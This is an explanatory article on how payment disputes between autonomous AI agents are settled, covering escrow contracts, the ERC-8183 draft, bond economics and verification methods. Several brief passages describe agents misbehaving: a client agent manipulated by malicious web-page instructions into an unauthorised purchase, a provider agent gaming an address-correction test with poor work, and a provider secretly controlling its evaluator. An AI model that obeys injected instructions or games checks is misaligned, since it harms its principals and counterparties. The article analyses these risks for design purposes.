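# Human and AI arbitration of disputed payments between autonomous agents

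## What happens when two AI agents disagree about a paid job?

Arbitration of payments between AI agents decides who gets the money when one agent has hired another and the two sides disagree about the job. An AI agent, in this sense, is software built around a language model. It works through a task in many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as search engines, databases and other programs. Some agents can now also spend money. The client is the agent that orders and pays for a job, and the provider is the agent that does it. Each acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal.

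### How one agent pays another

An agent pays from a wallet, a pair of cryptographic keys. The public key gives an address on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers), and the private key signs instructions to move money from that address, so any software that holds the private key can spend the money. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, notes that an agent can generate such a pair and start trading at once, without the identity papers a bank would demand. The money is nearly always a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer aims to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, found that one stablecoin, USDC, made up 99.6% of the value of agent-style payments.

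The most widely used system for such payments is x402, which began at Coinbase and Cloudflare in May 2025. It is named after HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which early web engineers reserved for online payments but which went unused for decades. Purchases go through without a person seeing a checkout page. The client's software requests something from a server, such as a database lookup, and the server responds with code 402 and a price. The client signs an authorisation to transfer that amount and repeats the request. A facilitator, a service that relays payments to the blockchain, then checks the authorisation, submits the transfer and pays the network's fee.

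Card payments are poorly suited to very small sums. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites Stripe's standard US online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee on a two-cent purchase would be about fifteen times the price. The paper also cites a settlement time of one to three business days.

An x402 transfer is also much harder to undo than a card payment. A cardholder can ask the bank for a chargeback, but *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that a facilitator only passes money on to the named seller and never returns any. Once the ledger has recorded the transfer, the buyer gets a refund only if whoever controls the seller's key chooses to send one. Hodge adds that the sequence has no place for a confirmation step, a hold or a review queue, because nothing comes between the agent's signature and the facilitator's broadcast. Undoing a payment is harder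 still if the seller has already spent the money on other agents' services. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research that Visa commissioned, finds no settled way to reverse a payment that has gone wrong along such a chain.

The buyer may also know very little about the seller. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a public registry of more than 170,000 agents across three blockchains. Only 3% to 15% of the entries, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description file and at least one live service.

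### Escrow and arbitration

Escrow is an old way to pay a stranger. A third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has done what was agreed. On a blockchain, that third party can be a smart contract, a program that the blockchain stores and runs as written and that can hold tokens. An escrow contract is a smart contract that holds a payment and releases or refunds it under fixed rules.

Xu proposes a system for the simplest case, in which one agent hires another to run a computation and deposits the payment in a contract. The provider submits a cryptographic proof that it completed the task, and the contract checks the proof and pays. In Xu's account, the contract serves as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court. This works for jobs that come with a proof a program can check, but much ordinary paid work, such as a translation, a market summary or a cleaned-up mailing list,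 does not.

When an escrow contract can't judge the work itself, it needs a decision from outside. A draft Ethereum standard, ERC-8183, gives the first decision to an evaluator, an address that the contract allows to approve or reject the work. Where a design lets the losing side object, the case then goes to an arbitrator, which may be a person, a panel or an AI system. In ordinary commerce, the winner of an arbitration sometimes needs a court to collect the award. An escrow contract already holds the money and can pay it out as the arbitrator rules, so a mistaken ruling takes effect as quickly as a correct one.

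### A $400 mailing list

Suppose a client agent puts $400 into escrow and hires a provider to take 10,000 customer records and return them "deduplicated, addresses corrected, ready for mailing". The provider delivers a file on time. The client checks it and finds that 600 of the addresses (6%) are wrong, but the agreement set no error limit.

The client can argue that "addresses corrected" means all the addresses, and that a list with 600 bad ones is not ready for mailing. The provider can answer that people move every week, that no list of this size is ever perfect, and that a client who wanted 99% accuracy should have asked for it. Both may accept the 6% figure and still disagree about who should get the $400. They may also disagree about the size of a fair refund. The job cost 4 cents a record, so a refund in proportion to the errors would be $24, but 600 letters to wrong addresses could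 easily cost the client's principal more than that in printing and postage. This is a dispute of interpretation, in which the parties disagree about what the agreement required or whether the work was good enough.

Small changes to the story produce quite different disputes. If the deadline passes and no file arrives, the client complains that the provider delivered nothing. Whether a file arrived is a question of fact that agreed evidence and a fixed check can settle, provided the parties agreed in advance where the file should go. If they did not, the provider may insist that it sent the list and that the client's server refused it.

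The provider may also deliver the wrong thing, such as a list of somebody else's customers, or the right list with the duplicates removed but the addresses left unchanged. Comparing the file with the order will usually reveal the error. The dispute is harder to settle if the client supplied the wrong source file, because the provider did what the order required but the client still can't use the result.

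In a complaint of poor work, as in the original story, the file and the job are the right ones, and only the quality is disputed. Inspecting the file can't establish what error limit applies, because the parties never wrote one down, so somebody has to supply it.

In a fourth kind of dispute, the company behind the client agent says that the agent was never authorised to buy the list. The company may have told the agent to spend no more than $50, or the agent may have followed malicious instructions hidden in a web page. The provider may have done the work correctly and in good faith. An arbitrator who sees only the order and the file cannot judge the dispute, because it depends on what the company permitted. Visa's summary names four parties who might be held responsible for such a purchase (the person who delegated the task, the platform that ran the agent, the company that built the model,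 and the merchant) and warns that clear precedents may not exist yet.

A real case can involve more than one of these complaints. A principal who dislikes the list has some incentive to claim that the agent lacked authority, because that claim avoids the argument about whether 6% is too many.

### Asking a person before the payment, or after it

Proposals to keep a human involved in agent payments can refer to two different jobs. One is to approve a payment beforehand, by checking the price, seller and purpose and deciding for the principal whether to buy. This guards well against the unauthorised order but does much less about the bad addresses, because nobody has made those errors yet. A careful approver might notice that the order lacks an error limit, but someone clicking through dozens of requests probably would not.

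The other job is the arbitrator's, who decides a dispute afterwards from the order, the file and two competing accounts. The arbitrator must be fair to both sides, unlike the approver, who owed loyalty to one. An arbitrator can weigh the 6%, but an escrow ruling can redirect only money that is still in escrow. The earlier approval can also affect the dispute, because a principal who personally approved the $400 order can hardly claim later that the agent had no authority to place it.

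Both cost money, and most agent payments are too small to cover the cost. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* notes that manual approval can cost more than the transfer itself, and Xu makes the same argument about human oversight in general. As a rough estimate, at an assumed wage of $30 an hour, one minute of a reviewer's time costs 50 cents, five times the value of a ten-cent payment. Half an hour on the $400 mailing list job would cost $15, under 4% of the price. A short human review is affordable at that price, but a long hearing with expert evidence probably isn't.

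Settling payments without any human involvement avoids these costs but makes errors final. An error on a single one-cent purchase hardly matters, but agents repeat purchases. The data company Bitquery describes a wallet on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase, that bought from the same seller about three times a second for 52 days, for about 0.7 cents each time, without anyone approving the purchases. That comes to more than 13 million purchases and over $90,000, yet no single payment would have been worth disputing if the goods had been worthless.

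### How much agents pay, and how little anyone can be sure of

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports the most prominent figure, a count by the analysis company Chainalysis of more than 138 million x402 payments on Base. A count of payments is a poor measure of trade because the facilitator pays the network fee, so anyone can move the same money between their own wallets millions of times at almost no cost. Public rankings also reward services for the number of payments they complete.

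Ling and colleagues traced 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base over 280 days to June 2026, to see whether the money left the group of wallets it came from. In 21% of payments, the wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a provably closed loop. Another 64% passed between wallets that the researchers could link, mostly through a common source of funds. The remaining 15% reached an apparently separate party. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times, then all stopped within two seconds of one another.

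From this, the researchers put genuine trade at between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure includes only money that reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue from a payer with no visible link to that service, so it leaves out honest sellers not listed there. The upper figure includes all trade they could not prove to be fictitious. It is about a hundred times the lower one, and blockchain records alone are not enough to show where the true value lies between them.

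Hodge estimated how much of the trade came from agents rather than ordinary scripts. He began with 198.9 million payments, worth $52.7 million, made on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. He judged that between 0.6% and 7.5% of this, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. His tests treat varied prices as a sign of an agent, and he concedes they may miss agents that buy one thing repeatedly. He also estimates that agents move $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits only the low end of his range.

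Investors' and vendors' figures vary just as widely. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives three values for the same 30 days: $24 million as reported, $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed circular trades. All these figures leave out agents that shop for consumers through card-linked wallets. Inc. Russia reports that daily spending through Stripe's agent wallet grew almost eighty-fold between early September and mid-November 2026, but Stripe has not disclosed the amounts.

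Estimates of payment size agree more closely. The totals of Ling and colleagues average 32 cents a payment, and Hodge's average 26. Visa's summary, which excludes identified wash and test activity, gives $15.0 million over 109.6 million payments to April 2026. That is about 14 cents each, although the same page describes the average as a fraction of a cent. A minority of larger transfers raises these averages. According to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*, Chainalysis found that over 87% of payments on Base were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. A Turkish report on the same research, *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, gives one to ten cents as the most common range. A few cents is a fair guess at the typical payment, though these counts also include the manufactured payments.

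The mailing list's $400 price is therefore more than a thousand times the average x402 payment. Jobs that one agent commissions from another are a separate and much smaller category. ASPERN's dashboard *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* lists 413,569 agent-to-agent jobs on Base and, on the Cardano blockchain, 17,831 escrows between agents since June 2025. It separately lists a total of $1.0 million settled between agents. Nobody appears to have audited these numbers, and none of them measures how many jobs ended in a dispute.

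## Who can release the money in escrow, and who gets it if nobody acts?

An escrow contract specifies, before any dispute begins, who can move the money and where it goes if nobody acts by a deadline. In the dispute over the $400 mailing list, those rules could matter more to the outcome than the 600 bad addresses.

ERC-8183, the draft standard that gives the first decision to an evaluator, has published rules and sample code. MPost's *Virtuals Protocol Unveils New ERC-8183 Standard To Enable Trustless Commerce* reports that Virtuals Protocol, a blockchain platform, developed it with the Ethereum Foundation. In late November 2026, nine months after its creation, the official page still marked it as a draft. Contributors to *ERC-8183*, a discussion thread on the developers' forum Ethereum Magicians, refer to a "v0.2", but this appears to be a version of ERC-8274, a related proposal for checking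 proofs, rather than a revision of the escrow rules.

### Six states and one evaluator

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) defines a job as a record with three addresses (client, provider and evaluator), a description, a budget and an expiry time. A job is in one of six states. It is Open while the parties agree on a price, Funded once the client has paid the budget into escrow, and Submitted once the provider has handed in the work. The other three states, Completed, Rejected and Expired, are final.

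| Change of state | Who can trigger it | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Open to Funded | Client | It moves from the client into escrow |
| Open to Rejected | Client | Nothing is in escrow yet |
| Funded to Submitted | Provider | It stays in escrow |
| Funded to Rejected | Evaluator | It returns to the client |
| Submitted to Completed | Evaluator | It goes to the provider, less any fees |
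| Submitted to Rejected | Evaluator | It returns to the client |
| Funded or Submitted to Expired | Anyone, after the expiry time | It returns to the client |

The provider can never release its own payment, and the client can release it only if it is also the evaluator. The evaluator may be a person, an AI system or another contract.

The contract can't inspect the work, because the provider records only a short reference to it, such as a hash (a fingerprint computed from the file), and sends the file itself by some other route. The blockchain can therefore prove that the provider submitted something on a certain day, but not that the client could open the file or that the file held a mailing list.

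An evaluator can only complete the job, which pays the provider the whole budget less fees, or reject it, which returns the whole budget to the client. The core rules don't provide for a $24 refund for the 600 bad addresses, though developers can attach optional contracts, called hooks, that move other money at the same time. A provider that offers to correct the addresses after a rejection needs a new job, because a job can't go from Rejected back to Funded. One contributor to the forum thread *ERC-8183* asked for a way to do this and pointed to Alkahest, an escrow system in which a provider can try again until the deadline.

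Crapis and colleagues write, "No dispute resolution or arbitration; reject/expire is final." A completed payment is also final. Any arbitration therefore has to happen before the evaluator acts. For example, the evaluator could be a contract that takes submissions from both sides and then completes or rejects the job. In later discussion on the forum, contributors agreed to limit the settlement step to the complete and reject calls and to do all other checking beforehand.

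In the sample code, whoever deploys the contract becomes its administrator and can replace the program while jobs are running. The administrator can also raise the platform's fee to as much as 100% of the budget, and the contract applies whatever fee is in force when the evaluator completes the job. Clients and providers using a contract built from this code must therefore trust whoever holds the administrator's key, as well as the evaluator.

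The sample code also departs from the written rules. Under those rules, either party can propose a price, and the client states the amount it expects when it pays, so that the payment fails if the price has changed. In the code, only the provider can set the price, and the check on the expected amount is missing. A provider could raise the price just before the client's payment goes through, up to the sum the client had authorised the contract to take.

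### A client that judges its own order

The draft explicitly allows the client to be the evaluator for jobs with no third party. Suppose the client in the mailing list job names itself evaluator, deposits $400 and sets the job to expire in seven days. The provider submits on day five and sends the file. The client downloads it, mails its letters and never evaluates the work. On day seven anyone can trigger the refund, which leaves the client with both the list and the $400.

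The client could get the money back sooner by rejecting the work, but letting the job expire leaves a milder record. A rejection is recorded with the address that made it. For an expired job, Crapis and colleagues recommend that reputation systems record a neutral or mildly negative signal, which may count against the client for failing to evaluate the work or against the provider for failing to submit it.

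The paper defends using a single evaluator on the ground that a client can't take its money back once the provider has started work. This is true only if the evaluator is someone other than the client, because a client that evaluates its own job can reject it halfway through the work, before the provider submits anything. For high-value jobs, the paper suggests relying on reputation or on staking, in which a party deposits money that it can lose. Reputation alone offers little protection, because an agent can generate a new address in moments.

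A contributor to the forum thread *ERC-8183* raised the opposite case, in which the provider secretly controls the evaluator. The evaluator approves an empty delivery, the contract pays, and the record looks like that of any successful job. The draft has no arbitration role above the evaluator, and the contributor suggested adding an optional one, held by an independent party that could re-examine a challenged decision.

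An independent evaluator removes the client's direct control over the payment, but somebody may bribe the evaluator, or it may fail to answer. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested the second case by running the unchanged escrow contract on a local blockchain. They gave eight language models eight jobs each, which involved hashing one or more documents so that a program could check every answer. All 64 answers were correct, but the contract paid for none of them when the evaluator didn't answer.

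The researchers then replaced the evaluator with a checking contract that the provider could call itself. The contract paid for 55 of the 64 jobs, and for all 64 once the software accepted small deviations from the required answer format. This works because a hash is either right or wrong. But the check used 3 to 21 times as much gas (the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation) as an ordinary approval. The mailing list job has no such check, so its provider would still be waiting for somebody's judgement.

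Sun and colleagues also used AI models as evaluators, feeding verdicts from 14 individual models and two committees on 120 written answers into the escrow. In 232 of the 1,920 resulting jobs (12%), the evaluator produced no usable verdict, so the job expired and the client got a refund. Some models had reached their output limit before giving a score, and others had given the score in a form that the software couldn't read. When the researchers read the same outputs more leniently, expiries fell to 141, and 67 of the jobs that no longer expired ended in payment instead of a refund.

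The contract lets an evaluator approve the work after the expiry time, as long as nobody has claimed the refund yet. If an approval and a refund claim are both submitted after expiry, whichever reaches the blockchain first determines who gets the money. The provider received payment in eight of twelve late cases.

In the sample code, an operator can set a fee for an independent evaluator, which gives the evaluator some reason to respond. The fee comes only out of completed payments, so an evaluator that rejects the work earns nothing. This gives evaluators a reason to approve the work as well as to respond promptly.

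### Two signatures out of three

Escrow can also work without an evaluator. In a two-of-three arrangement, the client, the provider and an arbitrator each hold one key, and the money moves when any two of them sign the same transfer. If the client is satisfied, it signs with the provider, and the arbitrator doesn't need to know about the job. If the client and provider disagree, the arbitrator signs with the side it favours. The two signers can split the money in any way they agree on, such as $376 for the provider and $24 for the client.

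An arbitrator cannot take the money alone, but if the client or the provider colludes with it, the two can send the money anywhere. The basic arrangement also has no rule for what happens if nobody acts. If the client stops responding and the arbitrator has gone out of business, the $400 stays locked for good. A client that already has its list can use this to bargain by offering to sign if the provider accepts $300. The provider, having finished the work, may well agree. Designers can add a deadline after which one party may move the money by itself, but they then have to choose which party.

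Under ERC-8183, a group of signers can also serve as the evaluator, an option MPost mentions for higher-value jobs. The group can only complete or reject the job, so it cannot send the money to an outside address. This also changes the effect of a deadlock, because the client can recover the $400 at expiry if the signers never agree.

### An arbiter who cannot keep the money

Circle, the company that issues USDC, designed its *Refund Protocol* (2025) contract to limit what a dishonest arbitrator can do. The arbitrator has three powers over an ordinary stablecoin purchase. It sets a lockup period, during which the contract holds the payment. It can refund the payment, but only to an address that the buyer named when paying. It can also let the seller withdraw early for a fee, if the seller has signed its consent. Once the lockup ends, the seller can withdraw without anyone's permission, unless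 someone has already refunded the payment.

The arbiter can't send a disputed $400 to itself or hold it forever. If nobody acts before the lockup ends, the seller gets the money, whereas under ERC-8183 it goes back to the client. But the contract has no delivery step, so the lockup runs out whether or not anything has arrived.

Circle concedes that an arbiter can still cheat by using a second address to buy goods, keeping them and approving its own refund. A buyer whose tokens sit with an exchange may also have no suitable refund address to name, and a buyer who pays in ordinary money through an intermediary may have no tokens at all. If the arbiter fills in the address for them, it regains the power to redirect the money. An agent that holds its own keys avoids this problem because it can name its own wallet.

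Early withdrawal shortens sellers' wait for their money. In Circle's example, an arbiter holds back only 5% of a seller's receipts for future refunds. If a refund is larger than the seller's remaining balance, the arbiter can pay it from its own funds, and the contract records a debt against the seller's later income. The arbiter is then somewhat like a lender, so it has a reason to care which sellers it accepts.

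The published refund function returns a whole payment. An arbiter could award the client $24 of the $400 only if the parties had split the money into several payments beforehand. Each payment also needs one transaction to enter the contract and another to leave it. Sellers can withdraw in batches, but Circle estimates that withdrawing 100 payments costs about ten times as much as withdrawing ten. For agents that sell database lookups at a few cents each, these transaction costs could use up much of the revenue.

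### Paying unless somebody objects

A critic in the *ERC-8183* forum thread argued that contracts should settle by default. The critic reasoned that challenges would be rare in a healthy market, so a contract should make undisputed jobs cheap and put evidence on the blockchain only when a dispute arises. Optimistic settlement follows this reasoning by paying the provider unless someone objects within a set period.

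*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), describes a version in which both sides post bonds. The provider deposits a stake before starting work. The system treats the job as successful unless the client challenges it within the dispute period and posts a matching bond. If software cannot resolve the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the contract releases or confiscates the deposits according to the ruling. An error found after the dispute period can still lower the provider's reputation score, although the money has already been released.

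This proposal is conceptual and has not been tested. Tomašev and colleagues don't specify the size of the bonds, the length of the dispute period or a time limit for the panel. A bond's size determines which complaints are worth making.

### When an objection is worth its cost

Suppose that the $400 will go to the provider unless the client objects. Let V be the amount that the client recovers if it wins, q its chance of winning, b the bond it forfeits if it loses, and f the cost it can't recover either way, such as a filing fee and the computing time spent on assembling evidence. Doing nothing brings the client zero. Objecting brings V with probability q, loses b with probability 1 − q, and costs f in both cases. On average, the client gains by objecting if

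qV − (1 − q)b − f > 0

which is the same as

q > (b + f) / (V + b).

With V = $400, f = $5 and a bond of $40, the client should object if its chance of winning is above 45/440, or about 0.10. If the bond equals V, the threshold rises to 405/800, or about 0.51. The table shows the threshold for other claims, with f still at $5.

| Amount the client could recover | No bond | $40 bond | $400 bond |
|---|---|---|---|
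| $400 (full refund) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| $24 (refund for the bad addresses only) | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| $4 | Never | Never | Never |

A bond equal to the amount in dispute always puts the threshold above one half, because the formula then reduces to 1/2 + f/(2V). This discourages objections in disputes of interpretation, where the odds are often near even. Suppose the client believes it has a 45% chance of persuading an arbitrator that 600 bad addresses make the list unfit for mailing. With a $40 bond, objecting gains the client $153 on average. With a $400 bond, it loses the client $45 on average, so a client with a reasonable complaint would stay silent.

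A small bond, by contrast, can make dishonest objections profitable. A client might receive a good list and object anyway, hoping for a mistaken ruling. If the arbitrator wrongly sides with such clients 15% of the time, then on average the dishonest client gains $21 with a $40 bond but loses $285 with a $400 bond. Setting a sensible bond therefore requires some idea of how often the arbitrator errs.

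The second row of the table shows a problem with basing the bond on the price of the job. A client that wants only $24 back would have to be almost certain of winning before it risked $400. It may do better to demand a full refund, so the rule encourages clients with small claims to exaggerate them. A bond proportional to the sum claimed would avoid this.

The result also depends on who receives the loser's stake. If the winning client received the provider's $400 stake as well as its refund, the threshold with a $400 bond would fall from 0.51 to 405/1,200, or about 0.34. Tomašev and colleagues leave open who receives a confiscated stake.

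The formula assumes that the client can afford the bond. A client that has just put $400 into escrow may not have another $400 available, however strong its case. Tomašev and colleagues warn more generally that users with fewer resources may have to rely on unverified or optimistic settlement because better checking costs more. A high bond would add to that disadvantage.

No bond can make it worthwhile to dispute a single small job, because even a client that is certain to win loses a dollar by spending $5 to recover $4. For a job of that size, the default rule in effect determines who gets the money, and most x402 payments are far smaller. A client could make a complaint worthwhile by combining jobs, since a hundred bad $4 jobs from one provider add up to $400, but the contract would have to let one proceeding cover them all. Otherwise, the client's practical remedy is to stop buying from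 that provider.

### Who gains from waiting

A default rule puts the burden of acting on whoever loses if nobody acts. Under ERC-8183 that is the provider, who needs a decision from the evaluator but cannot force one. The client gets a refund if the evaluator doesn't decide in time, so it gains from delay, most of all when it is also the evaluator. If the evaluator is independent, the client can still slow the decision by sending more evidence or questioning the order.

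If the provider gets the money when nobody acts, the client has to inspect the work and object in time. A dishonest provider can promise a corrected file and let the period run out. Some defects also appear only after the period ends. If the client that bought the mailing list checks only a small sample, it may not learn about the bad addresses until letters come back weeks later, after a three-day period has ended. A longer period helps the client but makes an honest provider wait for its money.

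An objection should pause the lockup period so that the seller can't profit by prolonging the dispute. Circle describes no way to pause it while the arbiter considers an appeal, so a seller who can keep the arbiter busy until the period ends can then withdraw the money.

A fairer arrangement would change the default as the job progresses. If the provider misses the delivery date, the client gets its money back. Once the provider has delivered, it gets paid unless the client objects within the agreed period. Each party therefore bears the risk of its own failure to act. If the client does object, the money stays in escrow for the arbitrator to decide by a deadline, and the parties still have to agree on what happens if the arbitrator misses it.

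Developers could build this on top of ERC-8183, because the evaluator can be a contract with its own rules. That contract could complete any job that nobody objected to in time and send the rest to an arbitrator. The underlying job would still refund the client at expiry, so the parties would have to set the expiry late enough to allow for delivery, objections and a ruling. If delivery is due on day 5, with three days for objections and seven for a ruling, the arbitrator might not decide until day 15. If the job expired on day 10, the client could object on day 8 and claim its refund on day 10, before the arbitrator had ruled.

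## Which disputes can software settle without a judge?

Software can settle a dispute if the parties have agreed on a check that gives the same answer whoever runs it. Under ERC-8183, a smart contract acting as evaluator can run such a check, and Crapis and colleagues give the example of verifying a cryptographic proof. In the $400 mailing list job, software could check that a file arrived with the right columns, but it could not decide whether 600 bad addresses are too many.

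### What each check proves

The available checks range from a simple inspection of a file's format to mathematical proofs about a computation, but all of them require trusting someone or something.

| Check | What it proves | Whom or what one must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Format or schema test | The file has the agreed columns and types of data | Whoever runs the test and reports the result |
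| Agreed test function | The file passes a program that the parties chose beforehand | Whoever runs it, its author and its reference data |
| Signed delivery record | The holder of a certain key signed for a certain file | The signer, and whoever dates the record |
| Notarised TLS transcript | A certain website gave this reply to this request | The notary and the website |
| Trusted hardware | A certain program ran unaltered on a protected chip | The chip's maker and the chip's security |
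| Re-execution | Other computers got the same output from the same program and input | An honest majority, or an honest challenger who is watching |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A certain program produced this output, even if its input stays secret | The cryptography, and whoever put the program into provable form |

A signed delivery record settles an argument about a missing file only if the right party signs it. The provider's signature shows only what the provider claims to have sent. A receipt from the client's server would be better evidence, but a dishonest client can refuse to issue one. The parties could instead name a neutral storage service in the order and treat its receipt as delivery, but both would then have to trust that service.

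TLS, the encryption behind "https" web addresses, assures a visitor that a reply came from the named site. The visitor can't normally prove this to anyone else, because the visitor holds the same session keys as the site and could have forged the reply. The TLSNotary protocol addresses this by having the visitor and a notary run the visitor's side of the connection together. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange without seeing its contents, and the visitor can later reveal selected parts. The provider of the mailing list could use this to show that it looked up an address in a postal database and received a particular answer.

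An arbitrator who reads the transcript later still has to trust the notary. TLSNotary (2026) acknowledges that a notary could help fabricate the entire exchange and that nobody outside the session could rule this out. Anyone relying on the transcript can demand signatures from several notaries, which TLSNotary describes as a safeguard against collusion.

Trusted hardware is a processor with a sealed area that the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it ran. In *A402*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such hardware to make payment and delivery depend on each other. The client's side signs a payment that becomes valid only when the provider supplies a secret number, and the completed signature reveals that number. The protocol uses this link to stop the provider from collecting the money while withholding the result. Li and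 colleagues' prototype handled 2,875 requests a second with a delay of about 350 milliseconds. They assume that the chip maker's verification service is honest, and they exclude attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

Re-execution works well for a fixed calculation but poorly for a language model, which may answer the same prompt differently each time. Zero-knowledge proofs require less trust but far more computation, roughly 100 to 10,000 times that of the original task according to *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025). *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) calls them infeasible for models with billions of parameters.

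These proofs are more practical for small calculations, such as a bill. In *TrustedARI* (2026), the client deposits the most that a metered service could cost. The contract then checks a zero-knowledge proof that the billing figures came from the server's authenticated reply, pays the fee and refunds the rest. The proof prevents anyone from altering the figures on the way to the contract, but it can't show that the server's meter was accurate.

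Grigor and colleagues measured how much notarising slows calls to five commercial language models. The first message in a session took about 15% to 80% longer than an ordinary call. By the 32nd message, each call took roughly two to eight times as long, because the notary had to process a growing transcript. Either delay is a few seconds, which hardly matters on a $400 job. A bigger problem is that the provider can replay an old proof or present only the transcripts that favour it.

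Developers have little shared infrastructure for these checks. ERC-8004, the standard behind the agent registry that Xiong and colleagues examined, also provides for a register of independent checks on agents' work, but the researchers found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks by 13 May 2026. According to a forum proposal, *Universal AI Inference Verification Registry*, ERC-8183 lets an evaluator verify a proof but defines no standard way to connect the evaluator to the proof.

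### Following the job through TessPay

*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) combines several of these checks into a system that verifies execution before it pays. The client agent first turns its principal's request into three records, called mandates. They state what the principal wants, which service it is buying and at what price, and what payment it authorises. TessPay stores the mandates and puts their hashes on a blockchain, so a later change to the order would be visible. The client then moves the $400 into escrow, and the system waits for the blockchain to confirm the deposit.

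A coordinating agent assigns the job to the provider. While the provider works, TLSNotary produces receipts for the handover of the task and for the provider's calls to its language model and to outside tools, such as an address database. A group of validators checks the receipts. TessPay combines them with a trusted-hardware report and a record of the provider's identity and software version. This bundle is the proof of task execution, and a single hash represents it on the blockchain.

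The coordinating agent submits that hash to the escrow contract. If the proof meets the job's conditions, the contract pays the provider. If verification fails or time runs out, the contract refunds the client.

The system requires more evidence when more money is at stake. Below $10, it relies mainly on an authorisation token and a simple receipt, and accepts some risk of disputes. Between $10 and $1,000, a range that includes the mailing list, each job gets its own escrow account and TLSNotary session. Above $1,000, the system requires several notaries or additional hardware evidence, and it may add a challenge period.

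Goenka and colleagues estimate that a mid-sized payment would take seconds to minutes under their design, but they report no prototype results and no measured processing times, costs or error rates. Their security analysis describes four hypothetical attacks and explains how the design should stop each one. In one, an intruder takes over the part of the system that controls verification. They argue that the intruder would obtain only records, because the keys that move money are stored elsewhere. But that part of the system also orders payments, so an intruder who could forge an approval might not need the keys.

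*TessIndex* (2026), a later paper by the same three authors, adds a "Disputed" state to the escrow contract and keeps the mandates and receipts as evidence. It doesn't specify who would decide a dispute, and it still lists performance tests and the study of attacks as future work.

Suppose the provider looks up every address, calls the agreed language model and returns the list with 600 errors. Every receipt in the proof could be genuine, and TessPay could release the $400. The proof shows that the provider performed certain actions, but the client wanted a list it could use for a mailing. Goenka and colleagues concede that pass-or-fail proofs may miss partial failures and "lazy" outputs. They propose using probabilistic models to compare the output with the principal's request, which would bring back a form of judgement.

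### Which parts of the mailing list software can check

Software can check the time of delivery against the agreed receipt. It can also detect the wrong list if the order includes a hash of the source file and each record keeps its customer number. The hash also protects the provider if the client supplied the wrong source file, because it shows which file the provider had to use.

Disputes over duplicate records are harder to settle. A program can find two identical rows, but "J. Smith" and "John Smith" at one address may be the same customer or a father and son. Software can apply a matching rule if the parties write one, but the rule will sometimes delete a real customer's record.

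"Addresses corrected" can also mean either that the addresses are valid or that they are current. A program can check whether an address exists in a postal database on a given date, but that doesn't show whether the customer still lives there.

Software can also partly check a claim that the client agent lacked authority. If the company signed a mandate with a $50 limit, software can detect that a $400 order exceeds it. But the mandate will not show whether a malicious web page manipulated the agent into placing an order within the limit. Trusted hardware, which Goenka and colleagues present as a defence against such manipulation, proves only which program ran. An agent can read and obey a malicious instruction while its program runs exactly as written.

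### A 2% limit and a sample of 200 records

A more precisely written order could let software settle the dispute over bad addresses. For example, the order could define an address as wrong if it does not match the customer's entry in a named database on the delivery date. It could limit wrong addresses to 2% and require a random sample of 200 records, which fails if nine or more are wrong.

If a fraction p of the whole list is wrong, the number of wrong records in the sample closely follows a binomial distribution. The chance that the list fails is

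P(fail) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 8.

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k records out of 200.

| Errors in the whole list | Average number in the sample | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 2% |
| 3% | 6 | 15% |
| 4% | 8 | 41% |
| 6% | 12 | 85% |
| 8% | 16 | 98% |

The threshold is nine because samples vary by chance, even though 2% of 200 is only four. If the list failed at five errors, a provider whose work exactly met the limit would lose 37% of the time. The higher threshold protects that provider, but it also gives the list with 600 errors a 15% chance of passing.

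A larger sample reduces both kinds of mistake. If 500 records are checked and the list fails when 18 or more have errors, a list with 6% errors would fail more than 99% of the time, and a list with 2% would fail about 1.3% of the time. If each lookup cost one cent, checking 200 records would cost $2 and checking 500 would cost $5. Checking all 10,000 would cost $100, a quarter of the price of the job, but the result would no longer depend on which records were sampled.

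A provider that knew in advance which 200 records would be checked could correct only those, and a client that could choose them would pick the ones most likely to be wrong. The provider should therefore submit a hash of the finished file before anyone draws the sample. A public random number published after that can select the records, so that neither side controls the choice.

A pass-or-fail rule still makes $400 depend on a single threshold. A list with 4% errors has close to an even chance of passing. If their escrow contract can split the payment, the parties could instead agree on a sliding scale, with a deduction for each percentage point above the limit.

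Many jobs can't be defined that precisely. A client that orders a persuasive market summary can specify its length, sources and deadline, but no fixed program can measure whether the summary is persuasive. The parties can write a scoring guide for a language model to apply, but the model would then be acting as a judge.

### Passing the test with poor work

A provider that knows the test can work towards passing it instead of doing the job well. Suppose that, under the order, an address counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the postal database. The provider could replace each doubtful address with any real one, and the letters would go to strangers. It could also delete the records it couldn't correct and claim they were duplicates. A random sample would catch neither trick, because every remaining record would pass. A better test would check the customer's name together with the address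 and count how many genuine customers remain.

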